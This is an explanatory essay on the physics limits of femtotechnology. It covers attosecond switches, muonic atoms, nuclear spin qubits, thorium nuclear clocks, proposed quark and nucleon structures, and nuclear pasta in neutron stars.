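The fastest switches use light. A light wave's electric field reverses direction about every femtosecond, and it can push electrons back and forth at that rate. In *Light-field control of real and virtual charge carriers*, Boolakee and colleagues (2022) fired two very short laser pulses at a strip of graphene between gold electrodes. Each pulse produced a burst of current whose direction depended on the shape of the light wave. By adjusting the pulses, they could make the bursts add up or cancel out, and so use the device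 as a logic gate.

*Light-induced quantum tunnelling current in graphene* (Sennary and colleagues, 2025) describes switching a current on and off in about 630 attoseconds (0.63 femtoseconds). That corresponds to 1.6 petahertz (1.6 × 10^15 cycles per second), and is more than a thousand times faster than a transistor that switches in a picosecond. It is also about the fastest switching Sandberg thought possible for molecular computers.

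Switches driven by laser pulses don't need to be small to reach that speed. Ordinary lenses can't focus visible light to a spot much narrower than half its wavelength, a few hundred nanometres, which is wider than several transistors on a modern chip. The lasers take up far more space. Nobody has built a computer from these switches. Ordinary electronics can't follow such quick changes, so researchers work out the timing by adjusting the laser pulses and comparing the average currents. In a processor, however, each result would have to control the next switch within about a femtosecond.

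Distance would then become a serious problem, because light travels only 190 nanometres in 630 attoseconds, about four gate spacings on Intel's chip. A processor 10 millimetres wide that took steps this short would have a delay ratio of about 50,000, even if its signals moved at the speed of light.

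## Whether nuclei work faster than atoms

Laser-driven switches already work close to the fastest rate that molecules can withstand, about 10^15 changes a second. Faster switches need a more tightly bound material, and de Garis suggests nuclei and the quarks inside them. He assumes that such parts would switch faster at least in proportion to their smaller size. Motion inside smaller natural systems does speed up by that much or more. But the nuclei that physicists have used to store bits switch more slowly than electrons, even when the electrons spread over a space roughly a million times wider.

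### Why smaller systems move faster

In quantum mechanics a particle is also a wave, and a shorter wave means more momentum. Only short waves fit into a small space, so a tightly confined particle has more momentum and more energy. If a particle of mass m has a distance R to move in, its momentum is roughly ħ/R. For a particle much slower than light, the energy is then about

E ≈ ħ²/2mR²

and for one that moves at nearly the speed of light, it is about ħc/R.

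More energy allows faster change, as in the Margolus-Levitin bound, and a common estimate of the time a change takes is ħ/E. *Inducing And Probing Charge Migration In Molecular Systems* (2025) uses this estimate for electrons that a laser pulse has set moving inside a molecule, with E as the gap between two energy levels. A gap of 5 electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, gives a time of 1.3 × 10^-16 seconds.

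The table applies these formulas at three scales, using values from NIST's *Fundamental Physical Constants* and a spacing of 1.8 femtometres between nucleons in a large nucleus. An MeV is a million electronvolts.

| Moving particle | Distance R | Energy | Time, ħ/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron in a hydrogen atom | 0.053 nanometres | 14 eV | 5 × 10^-17 s |
| Nucleon in a nucleus | 1.8 femtometres | 6 MeV | 10^-22 s |
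| Quark in a proton | 0.84 femtometres | 235 MeV | 3 × 10^-24 s |

These estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten. *Towards Zeptosecond-Scale Pulses from X-Ray Free-Electron Lasers* (2013) gives a similar range of timescales: tens to hundreds of attoseconds for an atom's outer electrons, about one attosecond for its inner electrons, and a predicted zeptosecond (10^-21 seconds) or so for nuclei.

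A nucleon is confined to a distance about 30,000 times smaller than hydrogen's electron is, and its natural time is about 500,000 times shorter. For a quark, the factors are about 60,000 and 17 million. The times shrink more than the distances because the particles also move faster. Hydrogen's electron travels at less than 1 per cent of the speed of light, a nucleon in a nucleus at roughly a tenth of the speed of light, and a quark at close to the speed of light. If natural motion were all that mattered, de Garis's assumption would be too cautious.

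### An atom 186 times smaller

Physicists can make a much smaller atom, called muonic hydrogen, by replacing hydrogen's electron with a muon, a particle with the same charge and 207 times the mass. The atom is 186 times smaller than ordinary hydrogen, rather than 207, because the proton is only about nine times heavier than the muon and so moves noticeably too.

Muonic hydrogen is 186 times narrower than ordinary hydrogen. In the formula for a slow particle, R² falls by a factor of 186² while the reduced mass rises by a factor of 186, so the energy is 186 times higher and the natural time 186 times shorter. The muon moves at the same typical speed as the electron, about 2,200 kilometres a second, but has 186 times less distance to cover. De Garis's rule that operating speed rises in direct proportion to shrinkage is exactly right here.

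| | Ordinary hydrogen | Muonic hydrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 53,000 femtometres | 285 femtometres |
| Energy needed to pull it apart | 13.6 eV | 2,530 eV |
| Natural unit of time | 2.4 × 10^-17 s | 1.3 × 10^-19 s |
| Photon emitted from the 2P state | 10.2 eV | 1,900 eV |
| Lifetime of the 2P state | 1.6 nanoseconds | 8.5 picoseconds |

(The unit of time here is half of ħ/E, by a convention of atomic physics.) An atom in the excited 2P state soon drops to the lowest level by emitting a photon. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) gives the state's lifetime as 1.6 nanoseconds in muonium. In this atom, which is almost the same size as hydrogen, an electron orbits a positive muon. *Proton Radius from Muonic Hydrogen Spectroscopy and Effect of Atomic Nucleus Motion* (2021) gives 8.5 picoseconds for muonic hydrogen. The ratio, 188, matches the expected 186 within rounding.

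The CREMA team has used these atoms to measure the proton. *The Proton Radius Puzzle* (2026) describes how each incoming muon passes through two stacks of very thin carbon foil, which detect it and trigger a laser. The muon then stops in thin hydrogen gas and forms an atom. Some atoms stay in a longer-lived excited state, called 2S, for about a microsecond. If the laser has the right frequency, it lifts about 30 per cent of these into the 2P state, and the team detects the X-rays they emit as they drop down. The frequency depends slightly on the proton's size, because a muon spends far more time inside the proton than an electron does. The first run found no signal because the team had tuned the laser for a larger proton. The team eventually measured a radius of 0.84 femtometres.

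If chemists could build molecules with muons, a molecular computer could be 186 times narrower and run 186 times faster, with the same delay ratio. Its chemical bonds would also be roughly 186 times stronger, which would raise Sandberg's limit for molecules from 10^15 changes a second to about 2 × 10^17.

A muon decays after 2.2 microseconds on average. That is still 1.7 × 10^13 of the atom's time units, about the number of cycles a 5-gigahertz processor completes in almost an hour. A muonic computer might therefore finish a long calculation before its muons decayed, but other processes could end it sooner. A muon can hold two nuclei of heavy hydrogen so close together that they fuse, and a nucleus can also capture the muon. *Laser Spectroscopy of Muonic Atoms and Ions* (2016) describes capture as a small effect in light atoms, but it matters more in heavy ones, so carbon or silicon would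 be a worse choice than hydrogen.

Replacing hydrogen's electron with a heavier particle would not shrink the atom to the nuclear scale. Even if the replacement were infinitely heavy, the proton would move around it, and the atom would be only 1,836 times smaller than normal. Its radius would be 29 femtometres, still much larger than a nucleon.

### Smaller but slower

The same electric force binds muonic hydrogen and ordinary hydrogen, and it acts on the same charges. Nuclei interact with their surroundings in other ways. Some of these interactions are very weak, and in those cases small size does not guarantee speed.

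Protons and electrons have a property called spin, which makes each a tiny magnet. In a magnetic field, the magnet's direction turns like the axis of a tilted spinning top. NIST lists the rate as 42.6 million turns a second per tesla of field for a proton and 28 billion for an electron, so a proton's spin turns 658 times more slowly in the same field. This is mainly because the proton's greater mass makes it a weaker magnet, and squeezing it into a smaller space wouldn't make its spin turn faster.

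Quantum computers made from phosphorus atoms in silicon allow a direct comparison, because they store bits in the spins of both nuclei and electrons. *An 11-qubit atom processor in silicon* (Edlbauer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a device with nine phosphorus nuclei and two electrons, one shared by four of the nuclei and the other by five. Each nucleus is a few femtometres wide, while each electron spreads over several nanometres. The settings used to drive the spins imply that a nucleus takes between 28 and 141 microseconds to flip, and an electron about 1.2. The gap is smaller in an earlier device with three nuclei and one electron. Figures in *Grover's algorithm in a four-qubit silicon processor above the fault-tolerant threshold* (Thorvaldson, Poulos and colleagues, 2024) imply that its nuclei flip in about 16 to 45 microseconds and its electron in about 3.

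A stronger radio signal would flip the nuclei faster, so these times are not physical limits. Edlbauer's team chose settings that gave accurate results, because driving the spins harder shifted their frequencies and eventually caused more errors in some of them. The relevant speed for a computer, however, is the speed at which its components work reliably.

The processor's nine nuclei are all the same size, but the one most strongly coupled to its electron flipped about five times faster than the slowest, even though the signal it received was only a third stronger. Coupling here means the strength of the interaction through which one thing changes another. It matters even more when two spins must act on each other.

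| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Two nuclear spins act on each other directly, in a molecule | milliseconds |
| A radio signal flips one nuclear spin | 28 to 141 microseconds |
| Two nuclear spins interact through a shared electron | about 2.3 microseconds per pulse |
| A microwave signal flips one electron spin | 1.2 microseconds |
| An electric field flips one nuclear spin with an electron's help (calculated) | 13 nanoseconds |
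| Two neighbouring electron spins act on each other | 0.8 nanoseconds |

*A genetic algorithm for finding pulse sequences for NMR quantum computing* gives the direct figure for nuclei. It concerns an older type of quantum computer that used whole molecules. Edlbauer and colleagues avoid this slow step by turning the shared electron through a full circle only when the nuclei are in a chosen state. The electron ends up where it started, and the turn changes the joint quantum state of the nuclei. Edlbauer and colleagues also cite the 0.8-nanosecond operation between two electrons, from an earlier experiment.

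The 13-nanosecond figure is from *Electric-dipole-induced nuclear electric resonance in silicon* (Su, Zhang and Huang, 2026), which proposes using an electric field to move an electron back and forth near a phosphorus nucleus. Nobody has built this yet, but if it works, the electron's motion will flip the nucleus about a thousand times faster than a radio signal normally does, with no change in the nucleus's size.

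Stronger coupling also lets in more noise. Su and colleagues point out that a nucleus interacts only weakly with everything around it, which makes it slow to control but also lets it keep its quantum state for a long time. In the 11-qubit processor, nuclear spins kept their states for up to 660 milliseconds with the help of corrective pulses, compared with about 0.35 milliseconds for the electrons. This makes nuclei good for memory and electrons better for fast operations, which is roughly how the processor uses them.

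These slow flips are consistent with the rule that more energy allows faster change. Lloyd explains that the energy of the nucleus's magnetism in the applied field sets how fast its spin can flip. By the Margolus-Levitin formula, a flip that takes 141 microseconds needs only 7 × 10^-12 eV. A nucleon's energy of motion inside the nucleus is about 10^18 times greater, but none of it helps to flip the spin.

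De Garis could reply that his computers would use the strong force between quarks, not magnetism. That force acts in 10^-22 seconds or less, so the experiments with spins don't prove that nuclear computers must be slow. But they show that small parts aren't automatically fast, and that a designer would have to find a way to control the strong force inside each component.

### A nuclear switch that takes minutes

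Thorium-229 provides another test, because one of its nuclear transitions has about as much energy as an atomic transition. Derevianko, Elwell and Hudson (2026), in *Colloquium*, explain that raising a nucleus to an excited state usually takes thousands to millions of electronvolts. In thorium-229, the changes in strong-force and electromagnetic energy almost cancel, leaving only 8.4 eV, slightly less than the 10.2 eV of hydrogen's 2P state.

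An excited hydrogen atom emits its photon after 1.6 nanoseconds. A bare thorium-229 nucleus, whose radius is about 9,000 times smaller, takes about 2,300 seconds, more than a trillion times longer. The nucleus is slow because it can release the energy only through a small change in its magnetism, and because it is very inefficient at emitting light whose wavelength is ten million times its own width.

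The delay changes greatly with the nucleus's surroundings. In some crystals it is about 600 seconds. If a nearby electron can take the energy directly, the delay falls to about ten microseconds, some 200 million times shorter than for the bare nucleus. Lifetimes vary even more from one nucleus to another. Derevianko and colleagues give lifetimes for long-lived excited states, known as isomers, from a few nanoseconds to more than 10^17 years, although the nuclei differ in width by only a small factor.

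A strong enough laser could flip the nucleus long before it decayed by itself, so the lifetime does not set the switching time. But the weak coupling that delays the decay also makes the nucleus hard to drive. Physicists first excited thorium-229 with a laser in 2024, 48 years after the first evidence that the state existed. *A continuous-wave vacuum ultraviolet laser for the nuclear clock* (2025) reported the first laser that could shine steadily at the required wavelength, 148.4 nanometres. It identified the lack of laser power within a narrow enough range of frequencies as the main obstacle to using these nuclei for quantum computing.

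Weak coupling is an advantage in a clock, because outside disturbances hardly affect the frequency. In October 2026, *A nuclear clock synchronized to 229Th* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reported a working clock based on the thorium transition. A detector measures how much laser light passes through a crystal containing thorium. When the laser's frequency drifts away from the transition, the absorption changes, and a feedback loop corrects the laser. Over one second, the frequency varied by about five parts in 10^13. At almost the same time, a separate group in Vienna built a similar clock, described in *A thorium-229 optical nuclear clock with feedback loop* (2026).

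In Huang and colleagues' crystal, an excited nucleus took an average of 631 seconds to decay. The clock can still run because it only has to monitor the light the nuclei absorb, but a computer would have to change the state of chosen nuclei and then read each one.

### Reaching a single nucleon

Light can change one component and leave its neighbours alone only if its wavelength isn't much longer than the component is wide. A photon's energy is hc divided by its wavelength, so a photon with a wavelength of one femtometre carries 1.24 GeV (billion electronvolts). That is more than the energy in a proton's mass, 0.94 GeV, and about 150 times the roughly 8 MeV that typically binds each nucleon in a nucleus. A photon with that much energy would be more likely to destroy the component than to switch it.

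Other probes are little better. An electron with the same wavelength would need almost the same energy, and a proton would need about 0.6 GeV of kinetic energy.

Atoms present the same problem at lower energies. Light with a wavelength of 0.18 nanometres, the spacing of atoms in diamond, carries about 7,000 eV per photon, while breaking a chemical bond takes only a few. Engineers get around this with wires and fine metal tips built from other atoms, but nobody has comparable tools made of nucleons.

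A signal can also pick out a component by frequency. The phosphorus nuclei in the silicon processor respond to radio waves that would be about 2 to 12 metres long in free space, and one antenna serves all of them. Each nucleus has a slightly different coupling to its electron, so it responds to a different frequency. Selecting a nucleus this way uses almost no energy, but it takes time. Two of the nuclei in Edlbauer and colleagues' processor respond to frequencies just 84 kilohertz apart, and a pulse much shorter than 12 microseconds contains too wide a range of frequencies to affect only one of them.

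Faster pulses need larger gaps between frequencies, which take more energy. Sandberg divides Planck's constant by the energy in a proton's mass to estimate the natural time for switching by nuclear reactions, which comes to about 4 × 10^-24 seconds. For a pulse that short to affect only one component, the frequencies of neighbouring components would have to differ by about 2 × 10^23 cycles a second, which corresponds to photon energies about 0.94 GeV apart. At this speed, selecting a component by frequency takes about as much energy as aiming light at it.

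A designer could avoid aiming altogether by letting each nucleon affect only its neighbours. But every switch would still need enough energy to change so quickly. Sandberg uses the relation that energy multiplied by time must be at least ħ, and prints a minimum of 3.75 × 10^-20 joules per operation. That doesn't follow from his own formula, which gives

E = ħ/t = (1.05 × 10^-34) / (4.4 × 10^-24) ≈ 2.4 × 10^-11 joules

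or about 149 MeV. The printed figure is more than 600 million times too low, and would suit a molecular switch that takes about three femtoseconds. The exponent may simply be a misprint, since a quarter of the energy in a proton's mass is 3.76 × 10^-11 joules, which is what the Margolus-Levitin formula requires for the same switching time.

The switch has to contain this energy, even if it does not lose it as heat. If all 10^15 nucleons in the model network switched at once, the space of one carbon atom would have to hold about 24,000 joules, roughly the energy released by six grams of TNT.

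Each nucleon would also have far more energy than the 8 MeV that holds it in place, so the component would tend to break up, as molecules do above Sandberg's limit. Replacing a typical bond energy of about 4 eV with 8 MeV raises that limit from 10^15 changes a second to about 2 × 10^21. This is two million times faster than molecules, but roughly a hundred times slower than Sandberg's estimate for nuclear switching. The energy limit therefore allows De Garis's factor of a million for speed, if anyone can make a nuclear component that switches by the strong force without breaking up.

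## Whether anything can be built below the size of an atom

A computer made of nuclear parts would need those parts to stay where the designer puts them. Atoms do this well, because chemical bonds hold each atom at a steady distance from a few neighbours. To build with smaller particles, De Garis proposed logic gates made of single quarks, and the engineer Alexander Bolonkin proposed rods and sheets made of nucleons, but neither design works as described. In simulations, nuclear matter forms rods and sheets inside neutron stars, but only under pressures that no engineer could supply.

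### Bits made of colour

Quarks have a property called colour, which is unrelated to ordinary colour. It does for the strong force what electric charge does for electricity, but it comes in three kinds (red, blue and green), each with an opposite, such as anti-red. Quarks act on each other by exchanging gluons. Each gluon carries one colour and one anti-colour, so a quark that absorbs a gluon can change colour.

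In his 2011 essay, de Garis lets a red quark stand for 1 and a blue quark for 0. His NOT gate, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, works in four steps:

1. A small region, which he calls a quark chamber, holds two gluons. One is blue and anti-red, and the other is red and anti-blue.
2. A red quark enters. It can't absorb the red and anti-blue gluon, because the colours before and after would not balance.
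3. It absorbs the blue and anti-red gluon instead. Red and anti-red cancel, which leaves blue.
4. The quark leaves the chamber blue, so the 1 has become a 0. A blue quark would absorb the other gluon and leave red.

His OR gate sends a gluon from one chamber to another. A red quark in the first chamber emits a red and anti-blue gluon, which turns any blue quark in the second chamber red. The output is therefore red if either input was. Together with an AND gate, this would be enough to build any digital computer.

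The NOT gate has a fault that de Garis doesn't discuss. A quark that has just turned blue is still in the chamber with the red and anti-blue gluon, and if it absorbs that gluon too, it turns red again. The gate gives the right answer only if the quark leaves after exactly one absorption.

De Garis does discuss a worse problem, which is that quarks and gluons can't be isolated. As two quarks move apart, the force between them stays at around 160,000 newtons, the weight of 16 tonnes, whereas electric forces weaken with distance. Each extra femtometre of separation therefore takes about 1,000 MeV, while creating a pion, a particle made of a quark and an antiquark, takes only 140 MeV. Long before a quark gets free, the energy turns into new particles, and the quark ends up inside one of them. Gluons carry colour too, so they can't travel alone between chambers. De Garis admits that his assumption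 of isolated quarks and gluons "seems unphysical and unrealistic".

Leaving the quarks inside a nucleon doesn't help, because their colours can't store information there. Each of a proton's three quarks is equally likely to be red, blue or green, and only the combination of the three has a definite state. Three quarks can have 27 different sets of colours, but only one combination of those sets is neutral overall. Every proton is in that one state, and a bit needs two. Swapping red and blue throughout a proton would produce exactly the same proton, so no measurement could identify one of its quarks as the red one.

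De Garis suggests some ways around this. Particles with six or more quarks might exist, and six quarks can form a neutral combination in five independent ways, which would be enough for a bit in principle. But gluons constantly mix these combinations, and a designer would have to prevent this mixing. Physicists have found particles of four and five quarks, but these fall apart within about 10^-20 seconds. He also hopes that a hot soup of free quarks and gluons might form chains as it cools, and that these could fit together like molecules in a cell. Colliders have made this soup at around two trillion degrees, but each droplet lasts about 10^-23 seconds, and nobody has seen such chains.

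### Fuzzy machines

Nucleons at least exist on their own, and most later discussion of femtotechnology has been about them. In his message of October 2000, Yudkowsky asked whether anyone had "run any numbers" on building with nucleons, and whether a machine could position them to within about a nucleon's radius, using energies like those that bind nuclei. He also wondered whether Greg Egan had done real calculations for the femtotechnology in his novel *Diaspora*. Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to build femtotechnology soon, but he thought people would accept nanotechnology more easily once they had something wilder to compare it with.

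Sandberg (2000) replied that femtotech was so far "just a neat word". He had tried to find a use for quark matter, but had seen no convincing model of anything as versatile as nanotechnology. Heat makes the parts of a nanotech device shake. In femtotechnology, he said, quantum uncertainty would take the place of this thermal noise, making a device "quite fuzzy", and strong forces would have to keep its particles in place.

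The formula for a confined particle's energy, ħ²/2mR², supports him. For a carbon atom held to within its own radius of about 0.08 nanometres, it gives 0.0003 eV, less than a ten-thousandth of the energy in a chemical bond. Room-temperature heat contributes about 0.026 eV, nearly a hundred times more, so heat is the main disturbance. For a nucleon held to within its own radius of 0.84 femtometres, the formula gives nearly 30 MeV, more than three times the 8 MeV or so that binds a nucleon in a nucleus.

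A nucleon therefore moves through the whole nucleus, which is more like a drop of liquid than a scaffold. Cooling a molecular machine would make its parts hold still, but the nucleons in a nuclear machine would keep moving this way even at absolute zero.

### Rods and sheets of nuclear matter

Bolonkin thought that engineers could build solid structures from nucleons if they arranged them carefully enough. *Femtotechnology* (Bolonkin, 2010) describes a string of alternating protons and neutrons, one nucleon wide. Strings could form nets and tubes, and a layer of nucleons would make a film. He calls these materials AB-matter and the string an AB-needle. A metre of the needle would weigh 10^-12 kilograms. He expects the needle to be millions of times stronger than carbon nanotubes, and thin enough to pass through a person without harming them. He also proposed AB-matter for spacecraft in the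 *Journal of Aerospace Engineering*.

Readers objected that large nuclei are unstable. He answered that an ordinary nucleus is a lump, in which every proton repels all the others at close range, while in a string most protons are far apart. His rule for stability allows up to about 90 protons and 240 nucleons within any sphere of radius three femtometres. At normal nuclear density such a sphere holds only about 19 nucleons, so a lump of nuclear matter of any size would pass the test, including lumps that would certainly fly apart.

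He also says that electrical repulsion keeps the string taut, with a tension that doesn't depend on its length. He calculates the tension by adding up the forces on the last proton. In a string made only of protons, its nearest neighbour pushes it with 75 newtons and the others bring the total to 123. The nuclear attraction can resist up to about 600 newtons, so he concludes that the string would hold.

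The tension in the middle is higher, however, because there every proton in one half pushes against every proton in the other. Let F be the force between neighbouring protons. One pair across the middle is one spacing apart and contributes F. Two pairs are two spacings apart, and each contributes F/4. Three pairs are three spacings apart, and each contributes F/9. The total is

F × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...)

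which keeps growing as the string gets longer. For N protons it comes to about F × (ln N + 0.2). With Bolonkin's own figures, a string of protons would snap at around 2,500 of them, when it was only four picometres long. Alternating neutrons with the protons reduces F to 19 newtons and helps a great deal, but that string would still break at about 25 centimetres. The model network's 10^15 components would need 1.75 metres.

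Bolonkin expects the string to capture electrons, which would cancel the repulsion between distant protons and might prevent this. The electrons would also weaken the tension he relies on to keep the string from curling up.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who trained as a physicist, raised a more basic objection, which Goertzel reports in his essay on femtotechnology. Nuclear matter behaves like a liquid with a very high surface tension. Surface tension pulls a liquid into the shape with the least surface for its volume, which is why a thin stream of water from a tap breaks into drops. A rod of nuclear matter should break into drops in the same way, and a sheet should gather into lumps.

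Nuclear matter has a surface tension of about 1 MeV per square femtometre, roughly 2 × 10^18 times that of water. This tension would pull a long rod out of shape, because a liquid cylinder longer than 4.5 times its radius would have less surface as a single ball. By the standard formula for a breaking jet, a rod one femtometre in radius would break up in about 10^-22 seconds. The liquid model is rough for something one nucleon wide, but measured binding energies also suggest that such a rod would collapse. Four nucleons in a line have three bonds. If each were as strong as the bond between the proton and neutron in heavy hydrogen, 2.2 MeV, the line's total binding energy would be less than 7 MeV. The same four nucleons bunched together form a helium nucleus, which has a binding energy of 28 MeV, so the line would release about 21 MeV by collapsing.

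Omohundro suggested that dynamic stabilisation, which keeps an unstable object in place by moving it constantly, might make the idea work. A pendulum, for example, can balance upside down if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. A nuclear rod would need corrections at least every 10^-22 seconds or so. A photon that oscillates at that rate carries 41 MeV, five times the energy that binds a nucleon to a nucleus, so corrections made with light would probably destroy the rod, and nobody has worked out another method.

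Goertzel also asked Murray Gell-Mann, the Nobel Prize-winning particle physicist who named quarks, and got a non-committal answer. In *There's Plenty More Room at the Bottom*, Goertzel calls Bolonkin's ideas "intriguing" but says stability is a serious problem and the calculations are often too hard to carry out, even where physicists trust their equations.

### A speck of nuclear matter without gravity

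Suppose someone packed 10^15 nucleons, one for each component of the model network, into a ball at nuclear density. The ball would be about the size of an atom, with a radius of 0.11 nanometres. What happened to it would depend on how many of the nucleons were protons.

If half are protons, as in light nuclei, the electrical energy is

(3/5) × Z²e²/(4πε₀R)

where Z is the number of protons, e the charge of each, R the ball's radius and ε₀ the constant that sets the strength of electric forces. For 5 × 10^14 protons this gives 3 × 10^11 joules, as much as 70 tonnes of TNT releases. Dividing it among the nucleons gives almost two billion MeV each. The strong force can hold a nucleon deep inside nuclear matter with only about 16 MeV, because it acts only between near neighbours, while every proton repels every other proton in the ball. The repulsion wins by a factor of about 100 million. The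 electrical energy is even two million times greater than the energy in the ball's mass, so nobody could put such an object together in the first place.

Electrons could cancel the charge only if they were inside the ball. The exclusion principle would then force them into states with energies up to about 270 MeV, with an average of 200 MeV. They would either escape or combine with protons to make neutrons. Caplan and Horowitz (2016), in *Astromaterial Science and Nuclear Pasta*, explain that electrons and protons combine this way inside neutron stars, where matter becomes richer in neutrons with depth.

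A ball made almost entirely of neutrons would avoid the problem of electrical repulsion. To keep that repulsion below 16 MeV per nucleon, it could contain no more than about one proton for every 22,000 nucleons. But neutrons don't stick together. A proton and a neutron can form a pair, but only with their spins pointing the same way. The exclusion principle prevents two neutrons with the same spin from sharing the lowest state, and with opposite spins their attraction is slightly too weak to bind them. In a large group, each extra neutron must also have a higher energy than the last. At nuclear density, pure neutron matter has about 16 MeV more energy per neutron than the same neutrons would have far apart. The ball would therefore expand at nearly a fifth of the speed of light and double in width in about 2 × 10^-18 seconds. The freed neutrons would then decay after about 15 minutes on average.

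Gravity holds neutron stars together, but a star needs roughly a tenth of the Sun's mass for this to work. In a ball this small, gravity would supply only about 10^-24 joules of binding energy, while holding the neutrons in would take more than 2,000 joules.

Given time to settle, 10^15 nucleons form ordinary nuclei with electrons around them. The most tightly bound arrangement is close to iron, and that many nucleons make a speck of iron about six micrometres wide, some 30,000 times wider than the ball.

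Jack Boyce, a physicist at Berkeley, made much the same argument in an early Usenet discussion with de Garis. He pointed out that the long range of electrical repulsion limits the size of nuclei, and that a builder who used neutrons instead could not hold them with electric or magnetic fields. A magnet can move a neutron slightly, but a field of one tesla changes its energy by only 6 × 10^-8 eV, about 10^14 times less than the energy that binds a neutron in a nucleus. Another participant, Stevephen Fulton, noted that a tool made of nucleons would stick to whatever it touched.

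### Strange matter

Strange quark matter, a hypothetical material, might be an exception to this argument. Protons and neutrons contain only up and down quarks. Strange quark matter would also contain strange quarks, which are heavier, and its quarks would form one large body instead of separate protons and neutrons. The exclusion principle applies to each kind of quark separately, so adding a third kind lets more quarks take low energies. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten proposed that this reduction in energy could outweigh the strange quark's extra mass. If so, strange quark matter would be more stable than iron, and lumps of it would hold together without gravity.

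Strange quark matter would have very little electric charge. An up quark has a charge of +2/3, and the down and strange quarks have −1/3 each, so the charges of equal numbers of the three cancel. The repulsion that would blow apart a large ball of protons and neutrons would almost disappear. A lump containing as many quarks as 10^15 nucleons would still be about the width of an atom.

Nobody has found any strange matter. Goertzel says respected theories probably disagree about whether large pieces would be stable. Even if they are, a computer would also need distinct parts. Sandberg pointed out in 1999 that quark matter might be "just a homogeneous glop of quarks", although he thought its excited states might add some structure. A lump of it would have surface tension like any other liquid, so rods of strange matter should also break into drops. Separate lumps of two different sizes could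 represent 0 and 1, but each bit would need a whole lump and a way to hold it in place.

### Inside a neutron star

A neutron star has more mass than the Sun in a ball 10 to 20 kilometres across, so its gravity supplies the pressure that a speck lacks. The table follows Caplan and Horowitz's account from the surface inwards. The last column is an assessment of what could in principle represent a bit.

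| Layer | Density in grams per cubic centimetre | Structure | Possible bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer crust | up to about 10^11 | crystal of nuclei among electrons | the type of nucleus at each site |
| Inner crust | about 10^11 to 10^14 | crystal of nuclei among free neutrons | the type of nucleus, or the position of a vortex |
| Bottom of the crust | about 10^14 | rods, sheets and other shapes | the shape in each region |
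| Core | above 3 × 10^14 | uniform liquid | none known |

The crust has the best-established structure. Electric repulsion keeps its nuclei evenly spaced, so it forms a crystal. Caplan and Horowitz describe simulations that follow every nucleus, in which the crystal withstands about ten billion times as much stress as steel before it breaks. Observations support the regular structure, since neutron stars that have stopped drawing in gas from a companion cool too quickly for a disordered crust. The strength figure is less certain. *Revisiting the Rheology of Neutron Star Crusts with Molecular Dynamics* (2026) recommends repeating the 2009 simulations with smaller crystal grains and slower deformation, which modern processors can handle.

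A crystal with more than one type of nucleus could store information in the order of its nuclei. Sandberg suggested this for the similar but less dense matter in white dwarf stars, with carbon-12 and carbon-13 as the two states. The components would be whole nuclei held apart by electric forces, so this is closer to extremely dense ordinary matter than to a machine built of nucleons. Changing a bit would be difficult because it means turning one nucleus into another or exchanging two of them. Deep in the crust, nuclear reactions may also destroy the less common nuclei, which would erase the record.

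The free neutrons in the inner crust flow without friction, and the star's rotation creates tiny whirlpools in them, called vortices. A vortex can catch on the crystal and later break free. *Vortex Dynamics in the Neutron Star Inner Crust* (2025) simulates this in three dimensions with a crystal whose nuclei can move, whereas earlier work had held them rigid. A trapped vortex stays in place until a strong enough force moves it, so it is the closest thing in the star to a bit that holds its value but can also be switched. Sandberg considered vortices as carriers of information but thought they would be sparse. In a star that spins 30 times a second, they are about 23 micrometres apart, which is roughly the average spacing between neurons in the cortex.

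### Nuclear pasta

At the bottom of the crust, the nuclei are so close that they begin to touch. The strong force pulls neighbouring nucleons together, while electrical repulsion pushes protons apart over longer distances. The balance between these forces produces shapes that physicists call nuclear pasta, with rods known as spaghetti and flat sheets as lasagna. These are the structures Bolonkin wanted. They don't break into drops because electrons fill the space between them and cancel the overall charge, and because the weight of the star above keeps everything packed together.

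Newton, Cantu and colleagues (2021), in *Glassy quantum nuclear pasta in neutron star crusts*, compared these shapes at different depths and found that several are stable against small changes at a given pressure, with energy barriers between them. They think the pasta is like glass, with different regions freezing into different shapes as the star cools to between 10^8 and 10^9 degrees. Each region is between 1 and 50 times as wide as the spacing of the pattern. At higher temperatures there is very little long-range order.

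More recent calculations produced an even greater variety of shapes. In *Three-dimensional orbital-free density functional theory description of nuclear pasta*, Nakamura and Sekizawa (2026) filled a simulated box with randomly placed clumps of protons and neutrons, then adjusted the densities by computer, step by step, to lower the energy. Most earlier calculations of this type had assumed a shape in advance. Small boxes contained mainly spheres and rods. Larger boxes also contained bent rods, crossed rods and a sheet with a hole in it. The largest, 40 femtometres wide, contained so many complicated shapes that the researchers gave up classifying them.

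In one pair of runs, with about 270 nucleons in a box 16 femtometres wide, one random start ended as a rod and the other as a sphere. Their energies differed by only 32 keV (thousand electronvolts), or about 0.1 keV per nucleon. An engineer designing a memory cell would look for two stable shapes with almost the same energy, and this pair is the best candidate for a stored bit in nuclear matter.

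This result is still far from a memory. The simulated box repeats endlessly in every direction, so the result applies to a region full of rods or a region full of spheres, and doesn't establish that one cell could differ from its neighbours. Newton and colleagues' smallest regions suggest that it might. Newton and colleagues also say that frozen regions may slowly rearrange themselves over an unknown time, so the data might fade. Nakamura and Sekizawa's steps search for a low energy and don't follow real time, so they don show how fast a cell could switch. No one has proposed a way to change the shape of one cell on purpose, or to read it.

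Nuclear pasta would be hard to use outside a star because it forms at around 10^20 times the pressure at the centre of the Earth, and a piece taken out of the star would explode. De Garis anticipated this problem in the Usenet discussion. He suggested that nuclei might show that femtotechnology is possible, as living cells do for nanotechnology. But he worried that the methods found in nature might leave engineers few options, for example if the only way to build with neutrons was to put them on a neutron star.

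### Life made of nuclei

The astronomer Frank Drake thought that complex nuclear machinery might arise without an engineer, which would answer the objection that nature offers no example of it. Centauri Dreams' *SETI at the Extremes* (2025) quotes his remarks from *Astronomy* magazine in 1973. He said that the outer layers of a neutron star contain more kinds of nuclei than the Earth has kinds of atoms, and that these nuclei might join into "macronuclei", as atoms join into the large molecules of living things. Evolution could then proceed as it did here.

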